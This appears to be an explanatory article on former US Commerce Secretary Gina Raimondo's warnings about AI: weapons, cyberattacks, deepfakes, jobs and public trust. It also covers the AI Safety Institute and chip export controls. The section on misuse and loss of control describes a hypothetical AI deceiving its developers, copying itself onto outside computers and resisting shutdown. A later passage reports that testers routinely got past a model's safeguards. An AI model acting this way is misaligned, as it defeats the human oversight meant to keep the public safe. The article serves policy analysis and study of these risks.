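# Gina Raimondo on the risks of AI: weapons, deception, jobs, trust and extinction

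## Raimondo's role and the record of what she said

Gina Raimondo is an American politician who served as US Secretary of Commerce under President Joe Biden from March 2021 to January 2025. Biden also made her his "point woman" on artificial intelligence, according to TIME's *How U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo is navigating America's AI future* (2024). That meant controlling who could get the chips used to train the most advanced systems and making sure the systems were safe. In speeches, articles and interviews, she warned of AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks, deepfakes (AI-made audio, images or video that pass for real people or events), mass unemployment and, more briefly, human extinction.

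Safety advocates believe advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, perhaps by escaping human control, and they want binding safeguards. Sceptics think those fears are overstated or that safety policy does more harm than good. To place Raimondo between them, readers need her own words, with their dates, and some knowledge of the office she held when she spoke.

### Why the Commerce Department

As commerce secretary, Raimondo was in charge of AI safety mostly because of two agencies she already ran. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develops measurement methods and writes technical standards, which companies mostly follow by choice. The Bureau of Industry and Security controls exports that matter for national security, and under Raimondo it restricted sales of advanced chips to China. She wanted the bureau to do more, and told a defence forum in December 2023 that her department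 needed extra money for the job (Martin, *‘We cannot let China get these chips’*, 2023). She also had business experience. Her official biography, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Gina M. Raimondo*, lists a venture capital firm that she founded before she became treasurer and then governor of Rhode Island.

Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023, put these agencies at the centre of US policy on AI. An executive order directs federal agencies without a vote in Congress, and a later president can cancel it. The U.S. Department of Commerce's press release that day, *Department of Commerce to Undertake Key Responsibilities in Historic Artificial Intelligence Executive Order*, listed each agency's tasks. NIST would develop standards for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and build environments to test them. The export bureau would invoke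 the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives the president powers over private industry, to make developers report how they tested their next models and protected them from theft. Another Commerce agency would study the risks and benefits of letting anyone download a model's weights, the numbers that make it work.

TIME's 2024 list of influential people in AI judged that, with no federal AI law in place, the order made Raimondo's department central almost by default. The order lasted less than fifteen months. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, President Donald Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, the day Raimondo left office.

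### The US AI Safety Institute

The administration created the US AI Safety Institute to give NIST the team it needed for the testing work. Raimondo announced the Institute on 1 November 2023 at the first international AI safety summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park. Vice President Kamala Harris also announced it that day, and some accounts credit the announcement to her. Raimondo said in *Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) that the Institute would sit inside NIST, help to develop standards for safety and security, and provide places to test frontier models for known and emerging risks.

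Over the next year she gathered partners for it. On 8 February 2024 she launched a consortium of more than 200 members. They included large companies, start-ups, academic teams, civil society groups, and state and local governments (NIST, 2024). Members were to help write guidelines on topics including red-teaming (deliberate attempts to find a model's flaws) and the watermarking of AI-made content. Amazon, IBM, Microsoft, Northrop Grumman and Pfizer sent people to a roundtable marking the launch. Raimondo also took reporters' questions, and Barr's *Commerce Secretary 'very worried' about AI being used nefariously in 2024 election* (2024) quotes several of her answers.

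In April 2024 Raimondo signed a partnership with Britain, whose own AI Safety Institute was already at work. In her prepared remarks at the signing, she said the two institutes would keep their tests and guidelines aligned as they developed them. In May, as a second summit opened in Seoul, she published the U.S. institute's strategy and announced a plan for an international network of AI safety institutes. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* lists the strategy's goals as advancing the science of AI safety, spreading good practice, and supporting the institutions and communities working on AI safety.

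That network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten members included Britain, Japan, Singapore, Canada, France, Kenya and the European Union, but not China. By then the Institute had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models for dangerous abilities before release. It had also just published its first joint test with the British institute, as Raimondo noted in *Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the Inaugural convening*.

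The Institute behind all these announcements was tiny. Rob Reich, a Stanford political philosopher, joined it in April 2024, five months after Bletchley, and thinks he was about its fifth hire. In *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* (2025), a talk he gave after leaving, he says that Congress never authorised or funded the Institute, and that the department paid for it with "couch change" from its existing budget. He jokes that one of his chief qualifications was that Stanford lent him to the government for nothing. By comparison, Raimondo said in a February 2024 speech, CSIS's *Secretary Raimondo* (2024), that the office handing out subsidies for chip factories, which Congress did create and fund, already had 200 staff.

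*It's Time for Congress to Support the AI Safety Institute*, by the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that wanted a stronger Institute, puts the Institute's funding for fiscal year 2024 at $10 million. That was less than Britain, the EU, Canada or Singapore had announced for theirs. The figure is hard to reconcile with Reich's account. The $10 million probably came out of NIST's ordinary budget rather than a separate fund for the Institute, but the sum was small either way.

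The Institute's legal footing was also weak, as both its supporters and its critics recognised, because Congress had not authorised it. The Center for AI Policy and leading AI companies wanted Congress to pass a law establishing it, and the companies wrote to Congress to ask for one. National Review's *How the Biden-Harris Administration Created an Unlawful AI Regulatory Agency* (2024) argued that a body without authorisation from Congress had no right to exist, and that the companies' enthusiasm was a sign that they expected to capture it. Congress passed no such law. Axios (2025) reported that its members had promised a good deal on AI but ended the session without any big legislative package.

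The Institute could not block a release. It could test a model only if the developer handed it over, and it could not punish a developer who ignored the results. In an NPR interview in May 2024, the host asked Raimondo whether the Institute had any power to stop companies from doing harmful things, and she answered that fines or criminal penalties would take an act of Congress (Tri States Public Radio, *Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo says "Congress needs to act" on AI*, 2024). In San Francisco she told her audience that the Institute was "not a regulator". Reich adds that the staff were careful to say they were not certifying anything as safe, since they ran a narrow range of tests, mostly on national security.

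Companies cooperated anyway, and to Reich's knowledge none had withdrawn by the time he left in January 2025. He thinks they did so simply out of self-interest, because an outside test let a company say that it was not the only judge of its own work, and might help it in court if something went badly wrong. This is plausible, though Reich had no part in the original negotiations. If he is right, companies would cooperate only as long as it benefited them.

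In February 2025, Fortune (2025) relayed reports that the Trump administration was about to dismiss as many as 500 people at NIST. The cuts were aimed at employees still on probation, which left the Institute vulnerable because it was only a year old and most of its staff were in that category. In March, Reich believed the cuts had not yet reached the Institute. The administration renamed it later that year.

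### Her texts and how to read them

Raimondo's main statements on AI risk from her time in office are of several kinds.

| Date | Occasion | Audience | Kind of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 July 2023 | Article in the *Financial Times* | Business and policy readers | Opinion article signed by Blinken and Raimondo |
| 1 November 2023 | AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park | Ministers, officials, companies | Speech, as prepared |
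| 2 December 2023 | Reagan National Defense Forum, California | Defence and security specialists | Conversation on stage, reported by Martin |
| 8 February 2024 | Launch of the consortium, Washington | Reporters | Unscripted answers, quoted by Barr |
| April 2024 | Signing of the US–UK partnership | British and American officials | Speech, as prepared |
| 22 May 2024 | NPR's *All Things Considered* | General public | Broadcast interview, transcript from Tri States Public Radio |
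| 2024 | List of influential people in AI | General public | Short magazine interview with TIME |
| November 2024 | First meeting of the international network, San Francisco | Government scientists, officials, AI companies | Speech, as prepared |

The department marks its copies of her speeches "as prepared for delivery", so she may have cut or added lines when she spoke. Cabinet secretaries also have speechwriters, and other offices often comment on drafts. A prepared speech is therefore good evidence of what the Biden administration was willing to publish under Raimondo's name, and somewhat weaker evidence of what she privately thought. She signed the *Financial Times* article with Antony Blinken, then Secretary of State, and nobody outside their two departments can tell which sentences came from whom.

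Her unscripted answers are closer to her own voice, but we read them as other people transcribed or reported them. NPR warns that a contractor prepares its transcripts in a hurry and that they may change. News reports mix quotation with the reporter's paraphrase, and only the quotations are her wording. The U.S. Department of Commerce's own summaries of meetings are the furthest from her words. *Readout of Secretary Raimondo’s AI Roundtable Following Launch of First-Ever Consortium* reports that she expressed a commitment to both safety and innovation but doesn't quote her. A view she expressed both in a prepared speech and in an answer to a reporter is better evidence of what she thinks than a view found in only one of them.

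The record is thin for 2025, and the table has no texts from that year. Raimondo left office on 20 January and no longer had a department to post her speeches. Her silence on a danger in 2025 is only weak evidence that she had stopped worrying about it.

In 2026 she began speaking often about AI again. She wrote a guest essay for the *New York Times* in March and gave a TED talk, *A plan to stop AI from automating our decline* (2026), released in April. On 1 October *TIME* published her essay *Why the U.S. Must Simultaneously Compete—and Cooperate—With China on AI* (2026). Two weeks later the Chinese news site 凤凰网 covered her remarks at a Bloomberg forum in New Delhi in *曾主掌对华芯片管制的美前商务部长，喊话AI全球合作* (2026). The article quotes her in Chinese, so it is a source for the substance of her remarks but not for her exact words. In November she spoke at Harvard, which The Harvard Crimson covered in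 *Former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Says Federal Government Unlikely To Respond Effectively* (2026).

These remarks came after her years in government and don't necessarily reflect what she thought then. AI models had changed a great deal, and so had her role. She was freer because she no longer spoke for an administration, but she had new interests to weigh. RAISE US, the nonprofit on AI and jobs that she leads, has large technology companies among its backers, according to Semafor's *Raimondo launches AI project with backing of tech giants*. She had also left open the possibility of running for president, according to the headline of Axios' *Raimondo charts moderate AI lane, leaves door open to 2028 run* (2026). A possible candidate chooses which dangers to emphasize with voters in mind, though none of this makes her later warnings insincere.

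### Misuse and loss of control, catastrophe and extinction

Warnings about AI are easy to misread because a speaker can mean very different things by "dangerous". It helps to ask separately what causes the harm and how large it is.

Biden's executive order, printed in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), includes three examples in its definition of a potentially dangerous model: one that makes it much easier for non-experts to produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, one that enables powerful cyberattacks, and one that permits the evasion of human control through deception. The first two are cases of misuse, in which people use an AI system for a harmful purpose. For example, a model might do what its user asks and talk someone with no laboratory training through growing a pathogen, which he then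 releases.

Deception by the model itself suggests a risk of loss of control, where an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and they cannot stop or correct it. This could happen without anyone intending harm, for example if a system copied itself onto computers its developers do not run and kept disrupting hospital networks from there after they tried to shut it down. The voluntary tests that companies agreed to with the Biden administration covered something like this, called autonomous replication, though by Reich's account they dealt mainly with weapons and cyberattacks. The term "loss of control" does not cover ordinary faults, such as a chatbot inventing a court case, because the developers can still fix the chatbot or switch it off.

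A catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on a very large scale, such as mass deaths. Lawmakers sometimes set the threshold low. A New York law on frontier models, as the law firm Mintz (2026) summarises it, counts an incident as catastrophic if it causes at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. An engineered epidemic that killed ten million people would far exceed that threshold, but humanity would still recover. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a collapse from which humanity never recovers. An epidemic that left no survivors, or too few to rebuild, would be an existential catastrophe.

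Either cause can produce harm of either size. A terrorist with a good enough pathogen could in principle end the human species, and an AI system that escapes its developers might do only a few million dollars' worth of damage before someone shuts it down. An official who warns about terrorists with pathogens has therefore named a cause without saying how much harm it might do, while calling AI an extinction risk leaves the cause unspecified.

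## Biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI in hostile hands

In their July 2023 article, Blinken and Raimondo listed the dangers of AI in one sentence. They wrote that AI might generate false information, reinforce bias and discrimination, serve repressive or destabilising purposes, or end up "proliferating the knowledge to make a bioweapon or conduct a cyber attack". They didn't estimate how likely such an attack was or how many people it might kill, and most of the article is about diplomacy and the benefits of AI.

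Making a biological weapon requires knowing which organism to use, how to obtain or build it, how to grow it, and what to do when a step goes wrong. Few people know all of this, and most of them have no wish to kill anyone. If people can learn the missing parts from a model, more of those who do want to kill will be able to make such a weapon. Hacking also takes knowledge, but a model can write the code as well, so the attacker may need to learn almost nothing.

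This argument assumes that would-be attackers mostly lack know-how, rather than equipment, materials or hands-on experience, and that a model helps them more than a search engine already does. The article doesn't defend either assumption.

### Whose hands are the wrong ones?

At Bletchley Park that November, Raimondo said the most advanced AI could be dangerous because people might misuse it or because it might not operate as intended. In her prepared speech, she asked every country to ensure that "dangerous AI technologies do not fall into the wrong hands". She compared the task to controlling nuclear weapons, on which the superpowers had managed to cooperate, but thought AI was harder because it involved all nations and private companies. She didn't mention another difference, which is that governments can count warheads and guard uranium, but a trained model is a set of files that a thief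 can copy without removing the original.

She didn't tell the summit whose hands she had in mind. A month later, at the Reagan National Defense Forum in California, she was much blunter. According to Breaking Defense's *‘Game on’* (2023), she called supercomputing, AI technology and AI chips "as deadly as any weapon that we could provide" if they reached the wrong hands, meaning China's. She said the US was a couple of years ahead and promised not to let China catch up. She was also asking Congress for money. Her export bureau had $200 million a year, which she compared to the price of a few fighter jets. Comparing chips to weapons was likely to appeal to an audience of defence specialists and lawmakers.

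By May 2024 she saw some room for agreement with Beijing. Asked in NPR's *Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo says "Congress needs to act"* where the US and China might find common ground on AI, she suggested preventing its use in nuclear weapons and bioterrorism, perhaps through a common standard, because "no one in the world wants that to happen". Her answer was unscripted, so it is fairly good evidence that she saw bioterrorism as a danger to China too.

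In San Francisco that November, Raimondo said that keeping dangerous AI from "malicious non-state actors that want to cause destruction and sow chaos" was bigger than politics. She also mentioned AI-assisted bioterrorism, but as a worry of national security experts, in a list with workers' fears for their jobs and parents' fears about deepfakes.

So Raimondo had two different kinds of adversary in mind. AI would strengthen and speed up the scientists, laboratories and army that a rival state like China already has, while it might supply a terrorist group with expertise it lacks. No single policy works well against both. Export controls do little to stop someone from asking a chatbot about pathogens, since he doesn't need to import ten thousand chips to do it. A government that trains its own models has no reason to submit them to an American agency for testing.

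### Export controls for rival states

Raimondo's department first restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, then designed new ones for the Chinese market that stayed within the limits. The department tightened the limits in autumn 2023, and Nvidia designed three more. At the Reagan forum, Martin reported, she warned that if a company redesigned a chip to get around the rules and the new chip still allowed China to do AI, she would control it "the very next day". She also wanted to deny whole classes of technology to China instead of blocking Chinese companies one at a time, since new ones kept appearing. That would work only if allies joined in. She complained at the forum that Japanese and German firms might sell China parts for chipmaking machines that the US had refused to supply.

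On 12 January 2025, eight days before she left office, Raimondo spoke to reporters about her last big measure, a new rule on AI exports. She said adversaries could use AI to "run nuclear simulations, develop bio weapons and advance their military", according to Defense One's *New AI-export rule aims to ease sales to allies* (2025). NTD's *Federal Government Announces New Export Restrictions on AI Tech* (2025) reports that she added on the same call that the risks to national security would grow as AI became more powerful. She had linked biological weapons to terrorism in San Francisco, but on this call she linked them to hostile governments.

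The rule she was announcing covered two things, as BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) explains:

- **Chips.** About twenty close allies and partners could buy freely. Countries under a US arms embargo, which include China, would still almost always be refused. Every other country got an allocation, and once it had used this up the bureau would turn down further licences. Outside the embargoed countries, small orders, up to about 1,700 advanced chips, needed no licence.
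- **Model weights.** Exporters needed permission to send the weights of the most powerful closed models to many countries. The threshold was 10<sup>26</sup> calculations in training. A government that obtained the weights could run a model without the expense of training it.

The rule exempted models whose weights anyone can download. Defense One describes this as an effort to support open research. The exemption also meant that both of Raimondo's adversaries could get a sufficiently capable open model, regardless of what happened to closed models.

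The bureau's announcement lists chemical and biological weapons, cyber operations and mass surveillance among the dangers. Raimondo, quoted in the announcement, refers more generally to "very real national security risks" and to keeping the technology from foreign adversaries.

Nvidia called the rule misguided and argued that it would squander the lead it was supposed to protect. Raimondo replied that no rule is perfect, and pointed to an unusually long comment period of 120 days. Companies had a year to comply. But on 13 May 2025, two days before the rule's main requirements were due to take effect, the Trump administration began to rescind it and told officials not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). It is therefore unknown whether the rule would have kept dangerous models from rival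 states.

In her *TIME* essay of October 2026, Raimondo still argues that the US must "outcompete China on the technology itself" while working with it on the risks. Two weeks later in New Delhi, 凤凰网 reported, she called going it alone a bad bet for safety and security and asked for common standards. Her support for cooperation goes back at least to her 2024 answer about nuclear weapons and bioterrorism, though it may surprise people who remember her as the official who cut off China's chips.

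### Testing models before terrorists can use them

The plan for countering small groups was to find out what a model could do before its public release. Raimondo's prepared San Francisco speech set a stricter standard: "If we can't certify an AI system is safe, it shouldn't be released." Her own Institute's tests were voluntary and narrow, and it did not certify any system as safe.

The Institute could measure particular dangers. Just before the San Francisco meeting, it set up a taskforce called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which it chaired, with members from the Departments of Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services. TIME reported that the taskforce would concentrate on nuclear and radiological dangers, chemical and biological dangers, cyberattacks, threats to critical infrastructure, and conventional military power. The choice of departments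 makes sense because much of the knowledge needed to judge an answer about nuclear weapons is secret, so a software company can't easily check the answer. The inclusion of conventional military power also shows that the government wanted to use testing to learn about rival armies as well as terrorists.

The Institute's first joint test with its British counterpart came out the same week. The two teams tested the biological, cyber and software development abilities of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They also attacked its safeguards, the training and filters meant to make it refuse harmful requests. Both found that people could "routinely" get around the safeguards, and noted that earlier research had found the same weakness in other companies' models.

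That result is worrying, but it covers only half of what Raimondo feared. A model with weak safeguards helps a terrorist only if it can give him useful information that he couldn't easily find elsewhere. Showing that a model can do this requires a different kind of experiment, with people in a laboratory.

### Can a chatbot teach a novice to build a virus?

The largest public experiment of this kind took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters off. Over eight weeks, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions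 in a real laboratory, with no teacher and no written protocols.

They worked on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks: keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus of a kind common in laboratories. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so, which is not a statistically significant difference.

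The AI group did somewhat better on smaller measures. About 69% of its members succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the other group, and they did so about six days sooner. They also tended to get further through each task before failing. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks after the fact, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

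This is evidence against the strong version of the 2023 warning, at least for the models of mid-2025. If a chatbot could turn an ordinary student into a capable virologist in eight weeks, the trial would probably have detected it, but it could easily have missed a smaller effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. Because hardly anyone in either group did, the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. An attacker would also have to buy materials, set up a laboratory and complete the tasks as a single project, none of which the participants had to do.

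The bigger problem is the age of the models. Anthropic now sorts its models by two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could in effect replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released that September, treats the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 abilities, because persistent weaknesses limit how far it can substitute for those experts. Anthropic (2026) applies CB-1 even to Claude Haiku 5.5, the small, fast model it sells for routine work, in its transparency hub.

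CB-1 is very close to what Raimondo and Blinken described in 2023, but treating a model as CB-1 does not mean that the developer has confirmed their warning. Anthropic applies the matching safeguards as a precaution. It has not watched beginners make weapons, and it judged Haiku 5.5 on automated tests alone. The newer models may be much better at teaching than those of 2025, or Anthropic may be being cautious. Repeating the Cambridge trial with 2026 models would help to settle which.

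Anthropic also assesses its own models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released three weeks before Opus 5.5, reports "some uncertainty" about whether the model falls short of CB-2. Outside reviewers at MCNAIR examined Anthropic's decision on this question and urged the company to develop new tests with third parties, run more trials with people, and commission independent risk assessments.

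Actual cases of misuse are hard to interpret. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had blocked a request for help with a grant application (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*). The proposed research would have altered chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, with a focus on how it spreads and evades immunity. But Anthropic couldn't tell whether the biological research it had blocked was legitimate, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Says It Blocked Possible Efforts to Build Biological Weapons* (2026), which quotes the *New York Times*. The users in these cases were also scientists, whereas the 2023 warning was about untrained attackers.

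### Cyberattacks and the codes that protect the internet

The evidence for Raimondo's cyber warning is stronger. A hacker needs no laboratory, so a model can do much more of the work. Ortutay reports that, according to Anthropic, elaborate attacks no longer require sophisticated skills, and lone individuals can now create threats they couldn't have created a year earlier. The company chose its most notable cases, so they don't show how common such attacks are. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that an industry letter in August 2026 predicted AI-enabled attacks would become more frequent and more complicated within months.

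States are also using these tools. *Anthropic disrupts bioweapons research efforts, Russian hacking, Chinese Claude misuse* (Vicens and Baptista, 2026) describes a suspected Russia-linked espionage campaign against Ukraine that used Claude. Anthropic also accused Chinese competitors of trying to extract Claude's capabilities. If such extraction works, a rival can gain some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights, which the January 2025 rule was meant to protect.

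In a joint statement in December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and had always been there. These new discoveries went beyond the danger Blinken and Raimondo had worried about, which was that models would pass on what experts already knew.

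The statement also supports Raimondo's case for testing before release. The companies found the problem first, told the government, and are moving their own systems to newer standards from her former agency, NIST, that don't have these weaknesses. They say there is no immediate threat to the public. They haven't published their methods, so outsiders can't judge how much the researchers contributed or how hard it would be for a criminal to use the findings in an attack. Both companies have tightened security around their most capable models, and they point out that labs outside the United States are also doing this research.

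## Deepfakes, jobs and the loss of public trust

Raimondo worried that deepfakes could leave people unable to believe what they see and hear. She also worried that people might distrust AI so much that they refuse to use it, which matters to a commerce secretary because American companies sell it. These are separate problems, since someone who uses a chatbot all day can still fall for a fake phone call.

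### The fake Biden call

In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire got phone calls in which an AI-made copy of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's presidential primary. Barr places the calls on the day of the primary, but the *Forfeiture Order* (2024) from the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American phone networks, puts them two days earlier. The primary was on 23 January, according to OPB's *A political consultant faces charges and fines for Biden deepfake robocalls* (2024), so the calls went out on the 21st. The commission fined Steve Kramer, the Democratic consultant behind them, $6 million under a law against disguising where a call comes from.

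Raimondo launched the AI Safety Institute's consortium eighteen days after the calls, and a reporter asked her about the calls. "I'll be honest, I'm very worried," she replied (Chalfant, 2024, *US commerce secretary is 'very worried' about AI*). She said AI could disrupt elections in America and abroad and was already starting to, "but it doesn't mean it has to happen." She also told reporters that the country had the tools to protect the election and that AI companies mostly wanted to do the right thing. Barr reports that she then added, "It's a big threat." She was similarly confident that humans were in charge when she raised the question of whether AI would end the human race.

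The tools she had in mind included watermarking, which hides a signal in AI-made sound or images so that software can recognise them later. This works only if the forger's program adds the signal and somebody checks for it. A voter who picks up the phone and hears what sounds like the president won't run a detector. On the day she spoke, the FCC announced that it was making AI-generated voices in robocalls illegal. That probably helps more against people like Kramer, whom the authorities can identify and fine, than against a caller overseas.

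In May, an NPR host asked her for a concrete example of the risks that new international agreements would reduce, and suggested misinformation or invasive surveillance. She answered "both and then some - misinformation, deepfakes," adding deepfakes herself. She then moved straight on to models that do things their developers didn't expect, and promised to test the most sophisticated ones before release. Such testing would have done little about the New Hampshire calls, because a voice-cloning program that produces a convincing imitation of Biden is working as intended.

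In her San Francisco speech that November, Raimondo brought up a different kind of deepfake, saying parents were worried that their children would "be harassed with deepfake explicit images". A fake nude picture can humiliate a teenager even if every classmate knows it's fake. A watermark might help a school or the police trace the picture, but it wouldn't undo the humiliation.

The emphasis on fraud came from Raimondo's department and its partners, and she does not seem to have singled it out in her main speeches and interviews. TIME reported that government agencies and philanthropies put up $11 million before the San Francisco meeting for research on the risks of synthetic content, including fraud, impersonation and child sexual abuse material. In CSIS's *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024), Elizabeth Kelly, the Institute's director, had also listed fabricated events, along with cyberattacks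 and chemical and biological weapons, as misuses that the Institute's draft guidance was meant to prevent.

### AI advertising in the 2026 midterms

The November 2026 midterm elections are a better test of Raimondo's fear than the 2024 race she was asked about. Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads, more than 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 cycle (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*), which implies roughly $60,000 in 2024. Spending is a poor measure of deception, though, because robocalls like Kramer's cost very little and would barely affect the total.

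The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, had found 33 AI-made ads by May 2026 and at least 164 by early September. By mid-October it had found 220 (Greenwood (2026), in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*). More than 70% of the AI campaign videos carried no notice that they used AI (Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*). Two political scientists who track the ads blame a patchwork of state laws (Ridout and Franz (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*).

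The real share of these ads without a notice may be higher, because ads with a disclaimer are easier to find. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) explains that the researchers look for ads by following news coverage, searching for AI disclaimers and watching for images that look artificial. The group says its total is an undercount, and the ads it misses probably include the most convincing fakes.

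Some of the ads are hard to classify as true or false. In March 2026 the National Republican Senatorial Committee published one in which an AI-generated James Talarico, a candidate for the Senate in Texas, reads out posts from his X account. PolitiFact (2026) found that Talarico wrote the posts but that the clips of him reading them are fake. Unlike the Biden call, then, the ad used a real message. A viewer still comes away believing he saw Talarico say those things, in a tone that Talarico's opponents chose.

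The AI-generated ads don't seem to have decided the election. Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of them, by Deck's figures, and the Democrats won control of Congress. Parties lose for many reasons, though, and the ads may have moved votes in particular races. Raimondo's broader fear was that AI would disrupt elections. So far it has done so mainly by making it routine for campaigns to show voters things that never happened.

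### From safety to innovation

When Raimondo spoke about trust in AI itself, she was usually defending her Institute against the charge that safety work slows companies down. TIME quotes her making the argument in San Francisco: "Safety breeds trust. Trust speeds adoption. Adoption leads to more innovation." Her reasoning was that testing makes AI safer, and customers who believe it is safe are more willing to use it. Their use brings in money and experience that help companies build better products. In her prepared text, she added that safety work could spare the industry heavier regulation later.

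Kelly had made the same argument almost word for word four months earlier. She told CSIS, a Washington think tank, that "safety promotes trust, which promotes adoption, which drives innovation," and said Raimondo often described the department's goal as safe innovation. This was evidently the department's standard answer, and it suited an audience of AI companies that took part in testing voluntarily.

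Raimondo called this a "virtuous cycle", but her three steps would form a cycle only if innovation also made AI safer. It might, if companies spent some of their new income on safety research, but they might equally spend it on more powerful models that are harder to test.

The argument that safety leads to trust is weaker than it sounds. Kelly's interviewer, Gregory Allen, compared AI to an electric car with a 10% chance of catching fire, which few people would buy. A driver cares about that risk because he would be in the car. Someone who uses a chatbot to write emails bears almost none of the risk that a stranger will use the same model to plan a cyberattack. Testing for cyberattacks therefore gives him little reason to change his mind about using it for emails, and he may not know that anyone ran the tests.

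Americans are uneasy about AI. In a September 2026 poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. The share who said too fast was 76% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans, according to Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted the government to protect workers (Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

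Raimondo could reply that people are uneasy because governments haven't done enough to make AI safe. The poll is compatible with that, but it doesn't show that more testing would reassure anyone. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who spoke to Ortutay and Sanders, is most worried about losing his job to self-driving trucks, which would be more likely if the trucks were perfectly safe.

Her claim that trust speeds adoption fits the evidence least well. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*, published the day after the poll closed. The poll covers only Americans while OpenAI's figure is worldwide, and someone can find ChatGPT reliable but still think the industry is moving too fast. Even so, AI has spread extremely quickly without first winning the public over. People adopt it because it is useful or free, or because their employer tells them to.

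Trust may matter more when a mistake would be serious. In the same poll, only 21% of adults had used AI, or planned to, to learn about a candidate or ballot issue, 12% to find out how to vote, and 10% to decide whom to vote for. Some of the others may not have needed help. But a hospital or bank choosing software, like a voter, has more to lose from a mistake than someone writing an email, so Raimondo's argument is more convincing for such customers.

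The last step, from adoption to innovation, is the easiest to believe, since paying customers help to fund the next model and their complaints show developers what to fix. Innovation also increases adoption, because better models attract more users. Safety helps mostly by protecting innovation from setbacks. Kelly told CSIS that if something goes wrong, it "can be one of the biggest blockers to innovation". That is a good reason to test models even if testing attracts no new customers.

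### "Replace the human mind"

Raimondo spent more of the San Francisco speech on jobs than on any other danger. She began by saying that new technology usually takes over certain tasks and some people lose their jobs, but over time they find new ones and the country gets richer. She said AI was different because it could "replace the human mind", and people and their jobs along with it. She asked the audience why anyone would choose to let that happen.

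She compared the danger to what had happened to American supply chains. Companies had pursued only efficiency and profit. They got cheaper goods and higher profits, but workers lost their jobs, their communities crumbled and the country's security suffered. The comparison was natural for her because she had spent much of her time in office on subsidies to bring chip factories back to the United States.

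The comparison is useful for showing who gains and who loses, since AI could make the country richer on average and still ruin particular towns or professions. It doesn't fit her claim about the human mind, though. Retraining is a sensible answer for factory workers whose jobs moved to China, because they could in principle learn to do something else, even if many never found work as good. But if AI can do whatever a mind can do, retraining is a poor answer because there may be no other work to train for.

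Most of Raimondo's proposals dealt with AI's effect on jobs. She wanted new training programmes and an education system that serves people throughout a long career. She also wanted society to choose uses of AI that supplement workers instead of replacing them, and developers to work "at a pace that allows us to adjust". That phrase leaves open whether she was asking them to slow down.

### A forecast of 10 to 15 percent unemployment

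After leaving office, Raimondo predicted in McKinsey's *Gina Raimondo on bolstering US competitiveness* that if AI keeps advancing at its current rate and nobody helps workers through the change, unemployment will reach 10% to 15%, and the country will also face "social unrest, political violence" and a weaker democracy. McKinsey gives no date for the interview, but her discussion of triple-digit tariffs and the government's purchases of stakes in companies suggests the second half of 2025 or early 2026.

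Raimondo gives the range of 10% to 15% as a warning about what will happen if the country does nothing, and in the same answer she calls herself an "AI enthusiast". She doesn't say how she arrived at the range or when unemployment would get that high. The American labour force is about 170 million people, so 10% unemployment would put about 17 million out of work, and 15% more than 25 million. Just under 7 million were unemployed in November 2026.

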